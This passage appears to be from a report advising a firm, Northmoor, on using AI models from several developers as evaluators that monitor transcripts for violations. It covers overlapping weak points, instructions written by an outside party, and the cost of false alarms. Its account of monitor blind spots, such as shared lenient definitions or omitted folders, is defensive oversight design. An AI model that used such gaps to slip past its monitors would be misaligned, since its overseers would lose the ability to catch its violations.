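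However, the AI judges that Weng and colleagues tested had largely different weak points, so models from several developers may still catch one another's accidental failures. Northmoor can measure how much its evaluators' weak points overlap by giving them all the same planted violations. A weaker model may be the better choice for a second evaluator if it catches violations that the main one misses.

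A second developer's model gives little protection if the same team writes the instructions for both models. The team could give both the same lenient definition of a violation or leave the same folder out of both lists. Someone outside the team should write at least one set of instructions. Northmoor may be reluctant to send its transcripts to a rival's servers, but it could run a model with openly available weights on its own machines.

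Three evaluators could together raise up to 600 false alarms a week, which would take 150 hours to check. If staff checked only the flags that two evaluators agreed on, they would save most of this time but miss violations that only one evaluator caught. Northmoor could instead use the second evaluator only for products close to release. If these account for 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator with the same false alarm rate would raise about 20 false alarms a week, which staff could check in five hours.
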